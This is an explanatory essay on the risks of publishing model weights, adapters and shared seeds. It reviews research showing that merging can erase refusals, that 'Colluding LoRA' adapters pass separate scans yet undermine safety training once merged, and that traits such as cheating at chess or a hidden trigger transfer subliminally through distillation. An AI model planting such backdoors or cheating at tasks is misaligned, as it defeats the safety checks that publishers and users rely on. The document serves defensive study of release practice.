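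US policy has since moved further towards release. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told federal agencies to encourage open-source and open-weight models, partly because it saw a strategic advantage in other countries using American ones. It also assigned a Commerce Department centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. But no general federal rule appears to require developers to pass a marginal-risk test before publishing weights.

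Small increases in capability can add up to a large one. Suppose a model that scores 100 would give attackers serious help, and the best public model scores 80. Four developers then publish models, each five points better than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but the fourth model reaches 100. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

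One objection to withholding a model is that it protects nobody if an equally capable one is already public. That is a good argument for a developer whose model only matches what people can already download, but not for one whose model would be the first to reach a dangerous level of capability. Developers can prepare for that case by deciding, before they see the test results, the level of capability at which they will not publish.

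### An adapter and its neighbours

After releasing an adapter, the publisher can't take back the copies or any training data the adapter memorised. To measure what the adapter adds, the publisher should compare how the base model performs with it, with good written instructions instead, and with adapters that are already public. File size is a poor guide to how much an adapter adds, since a 26-byte TinyLoRA adapter raised a model's maths scores.

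An adapter that behaves well in these tests may behave differently on an updated base, or when someone merges it with other adapters. Testing each adapter separately can miss the problem. Suppose the base model scores the correct answer to a maths question at 2.0 and the best wrong answer at 1.5, and picks the higher one. Two adapters each lower the correct answer's score by 0.3. Either adapter alone leaves that score at 1.7, so the model still answers correctly, but both together lower it to 1.4, and the model picks the wrong answer.

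Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, measured such losses in public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first checked that each adapter was for exactly this base and changed its weights by more than a trivial amount. They then merged four that passed, for maths, code, medicine and general language tasks:

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
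| Base alone | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Four adapters at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Four adapters at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |

Merging may not account for the whole loss. Aharon and colleagues ran six tests with one adapter at a time, and in three of them the score was lower than the base model's. Merge strength also matters a great deal, since halving it restored nearly all of the maths score.

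The check on the base version was important. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3, and a merge that included it lost 21.7 points on school maths, compared with 9.2 in a matching run without it. Of 80 public adapters that Aharon and colleagues picked at random, only six passed both checks.

Safety behaviour can also disappear in a merge. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of the small model Gemma-3-1B-IT. They trained one to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-step scale, and it got 77% right. They trained the other to refuse attempts to trick it into harmful answers, and it refused 88% of them. They then merged the two with four standard methods. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the attacks but graded at most 12.9% of the requests correctly, which is worse than guessing.

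These were full fine-tunes, but adapters could fail the same way. The two weight changes were nearly orthogonal (cosine 0.011), so a publisher can't assume that adapters are compatible just because their weight changes point in different directions. The refusal change was four to five times larger in each layer, and Choudhary and colleagues think it drowned out the other. When they trained the refusal model on less data, one merging method gave nearly the opposite result, with the merged model grading 20% of requests correctly but refusing only 29% of attacks. All the merges gave the two models equal weight, which in a plain average halves each change. The researchers report no test of the grading change alone at half strength, so the halving may explain part of the loss.

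The failures in these two studies were accidental, but *Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that someone can cause such failures deliberately. It describes adapters that appear harmless and useful when tested individually but undermine a model's safety training when merged in the ordinary way. A hosting site that scans each upload separately would miss them.

Nobody can test every combination of adapters. A base model with 200 public adapters has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. An adapter's publisher can reasonably test it alone on the exact base, then with the few adapters that people are most likely to add. Only the person who makes a merged model knows its full contents, so they should test the finished model as if it were new, including what it refuses.

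### A seed that many developers share

The publisher of a seed seems to have the easiest decision. A random backbone contains nothing learned, so publishing its seed adds no capability to what is already public. Whoever publishes the trained parts has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the complete model is powerful, that publisher needs to run the same worst-case tests as the publisher of a pretrained base, because other people can train the model further.

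The publisher can't undo other groups' adoption of a seed. If 500 groups train adapters for one seed, as Hazan and colleagues imagine with their universal base, replacing a faulty seed means retraining all 500 adapters.

A common seed also gives all these models the same starting weights, which may make it easier for unwanted traits to pass between them. This concern comes from research on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another by training on data with no visible connection to the trait. In the original experiments, by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model was trained on the numbers and came to prefer owls too. The preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which suggested that traits pass this way only between models that share a base.

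Skills and behaviors can pass between models in this way, as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to count letters, then trained a second copy of the same base model on the first one's answers to unrelated questions. The second copy's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another test, a student model trained only on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

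### Why the starting weights might matter

A network with a single trained weight, w, shows how this could work. It computes two outputs, 2w for the task and 3w for something irrelevant. Teacher and student both start with w = 1. The teacher trains on the task until w is 1.5, which also moves its irrelevant output from 3 to 4.5. The student trains only to match that 4.5, so its w also becomes 1.5 and its task output becomes 3, the same as the teacher's. If the student had started with a different random multiplier for the irrelevant output, −3 instead of 3, it would have matched 4.5 with w = −1.5, and its task output would have been −3.

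Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, found this pattern in a small network that started from random weights. The teacher learned to read MNIST digits, while the student learned only to match some extra outputs of the teacher on images of random noise. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then recognised 75% of real digits without having trained on any, while one with different starting weights got 9.5%, no better than guessing.

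In language models, the starting weights matter less. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave teacher models a favourite animal and trained student models on the teachers' number sequences, using two families of small models. They counted the runs in which the student was more likely to name the animal than any control student was. The table gives this count and the median gain in those runs, in percentage points.

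| What teacher and student shared | Pythia: runs | Pythia: gain | OLMo: runs | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Order of the data (Pythia) or text collection (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| None of these | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every row, so transfer does not require shared starting weights. Sharing them strengthened transfer in Pythia but not in OLMo, and it gave no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its finished text.

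Two developers who use the same published seed but different data would be closest to the second row, because their models would share random numbers but not what they learned. If one developer distributes a finished model and others fine-tune copies of it, those copies would be in the first row, where transfer was by far the strongest. The same is true of fine-tuned copies of any pretrained base.

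### Whether this applies to frozen random backbones

None of these experiments used a frozen random backbone with adapters. In all of them, pretraining or ordinary training had changed the random starting weights, whereas a LottaLoRA backbone keeps its random values. This difference could make the problem worse, because the models' backbone weights stay identical, or milder, because random weights hold no concepts, such as owls, for the numbers to affect.

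The closest tests had different results. Li and colleagues froze the random output layers of their digit network and trained only the layer beneath, and the student reached 73% accuracy. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a similar network in which the student's weight matrices were frozen and only the biases (constants that each layer adds) could change, and accuracy stayed near 10%. LottaLoRA falls between the two because it freezes every random matrix but lets adapters change what each layer computes.

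Training with adapters may itself increase the risk. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on a liking for wolves to Qwen2.5-7B. The model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, 50.4% after training with a rank-32 adapter, and 22.0% with a rank-256 adapter. In their tests, the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Even the rank-32 model named wolves in only 12.9% of answers when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction used in training.

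*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports the least transfer with full fine-tuning, both for letter counting and for a hidden trigger. But Tang and colleagues transferred a preference between fully fine-tuned Pythia models, so transfer doesn't require adapters. LottaLoRA developers train mostly low-rank adapters, so they can't count on whatever protection full fine-tuning gives.

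Sharing a seed passes traits from one model to another only if someone trains one on the other's outputs, as developers do when they move an adapter by distillation. The risk is therefore a weak reason to withhold a common seed. Instead, developers who distil from another model on the same seed should record which model it was and test the new model for its known faults, because removing suspicious words from the training text may not keep those faults out.

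A direct experiment would take little compute, at least on MNIST. Researchers could train a teacher adapter to read digits on one backbone, then train student adapters on the teacher's outputs unrelated to digits, half of them on the same backbone and half on backbones from other seeds. If only the first group learned to read digits, the publisher of a common seed would have to warn its users.

### A worked release record

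A release record should list what the release contains, what went into it and what has not been tested. Publishers could easily forget to list the optimiser state, a set of running averages that training software keeps and that some developers publish so that others can resume training. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, copied one of these averages from a model that had been learning from a teacher model with a preference for owls into a matching neutral model. The neutral model's weights and outputs were unchanged at first, so testing the weights on the day of release would not have revealed the effect. Both drifted later, as the model trained on new data unrelated to the teacher.

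The record below covers three hypothetical releases: a company's base model, the clinic's appointment adapter for that model, and a research group's seed for generating random backbones.

| Entry | Base model | Clinic's adapter | Common seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 3.4 GB of weights, with SHA-256 hashes | 35 MB, with a SHA-256 hash | one 128-bit integer, with a hash of each matrix it generates |
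| Also needed | nothing | version 1.2 of the base, with its hash; α/r scaling | the reconstruction specification |
| Source of the numbers | web text up to March 2026; 2 million answers from a named open model | 4,000 questions and answers by clinic staff; no patient records; no text from other models | a public draw on a date announced beforehand |
| Capability added | after hostile fine-tuning, no better than two named open models on biology and security tests in October 2026 | 94% of appointment questions right; the base with written instructions gets 71% | none |
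| Level that would have stopped release | serious help to a novice in biology or cyberattacks, whatever other models can do | any patient's details in 10,000 test answers | a flaw that makes the backbone easy to manipulate |
| Refusals | fine-tuning removed them, so users should add their own safeguards | declines 98 of 100 questions about drug doses | none, because the backbone can't answer questions |
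| Combinations tested | the five most popular adapters for version 1.1 | with a Spanish adapter, declines 97 of 100 dose questions; with a summarising adapter, 61, so users shouldn't merge those two | two adapters for different tasks, each on its own |
| Not tested | languages other than English | other base versions, other adapters | whether traits pass between models that share the seed |
| Optimiser state | not included | not included | none exists |
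| Permanent effects | copies keep working and accept new adapters | copies keep working, along with anything they memorised | adapters need retraining if the group replaces the seed |
| Terms and contact | licence, provider's name, address for reports | the base's licence and the clinic's own, address for reports | no restrictions on the seed, address for reports |

The clinic's adapter is safe when tested alone, and the summarising adapter might be too. Only testing the two together shows that the merged model would answer many of the drug-dose questions the clinic wanted it to decline. If the clinic discovers another bad combination after release, it can't recall the adapter, but it can add a dated warning to the record under the file's hash, where people who already have a copy can find it.
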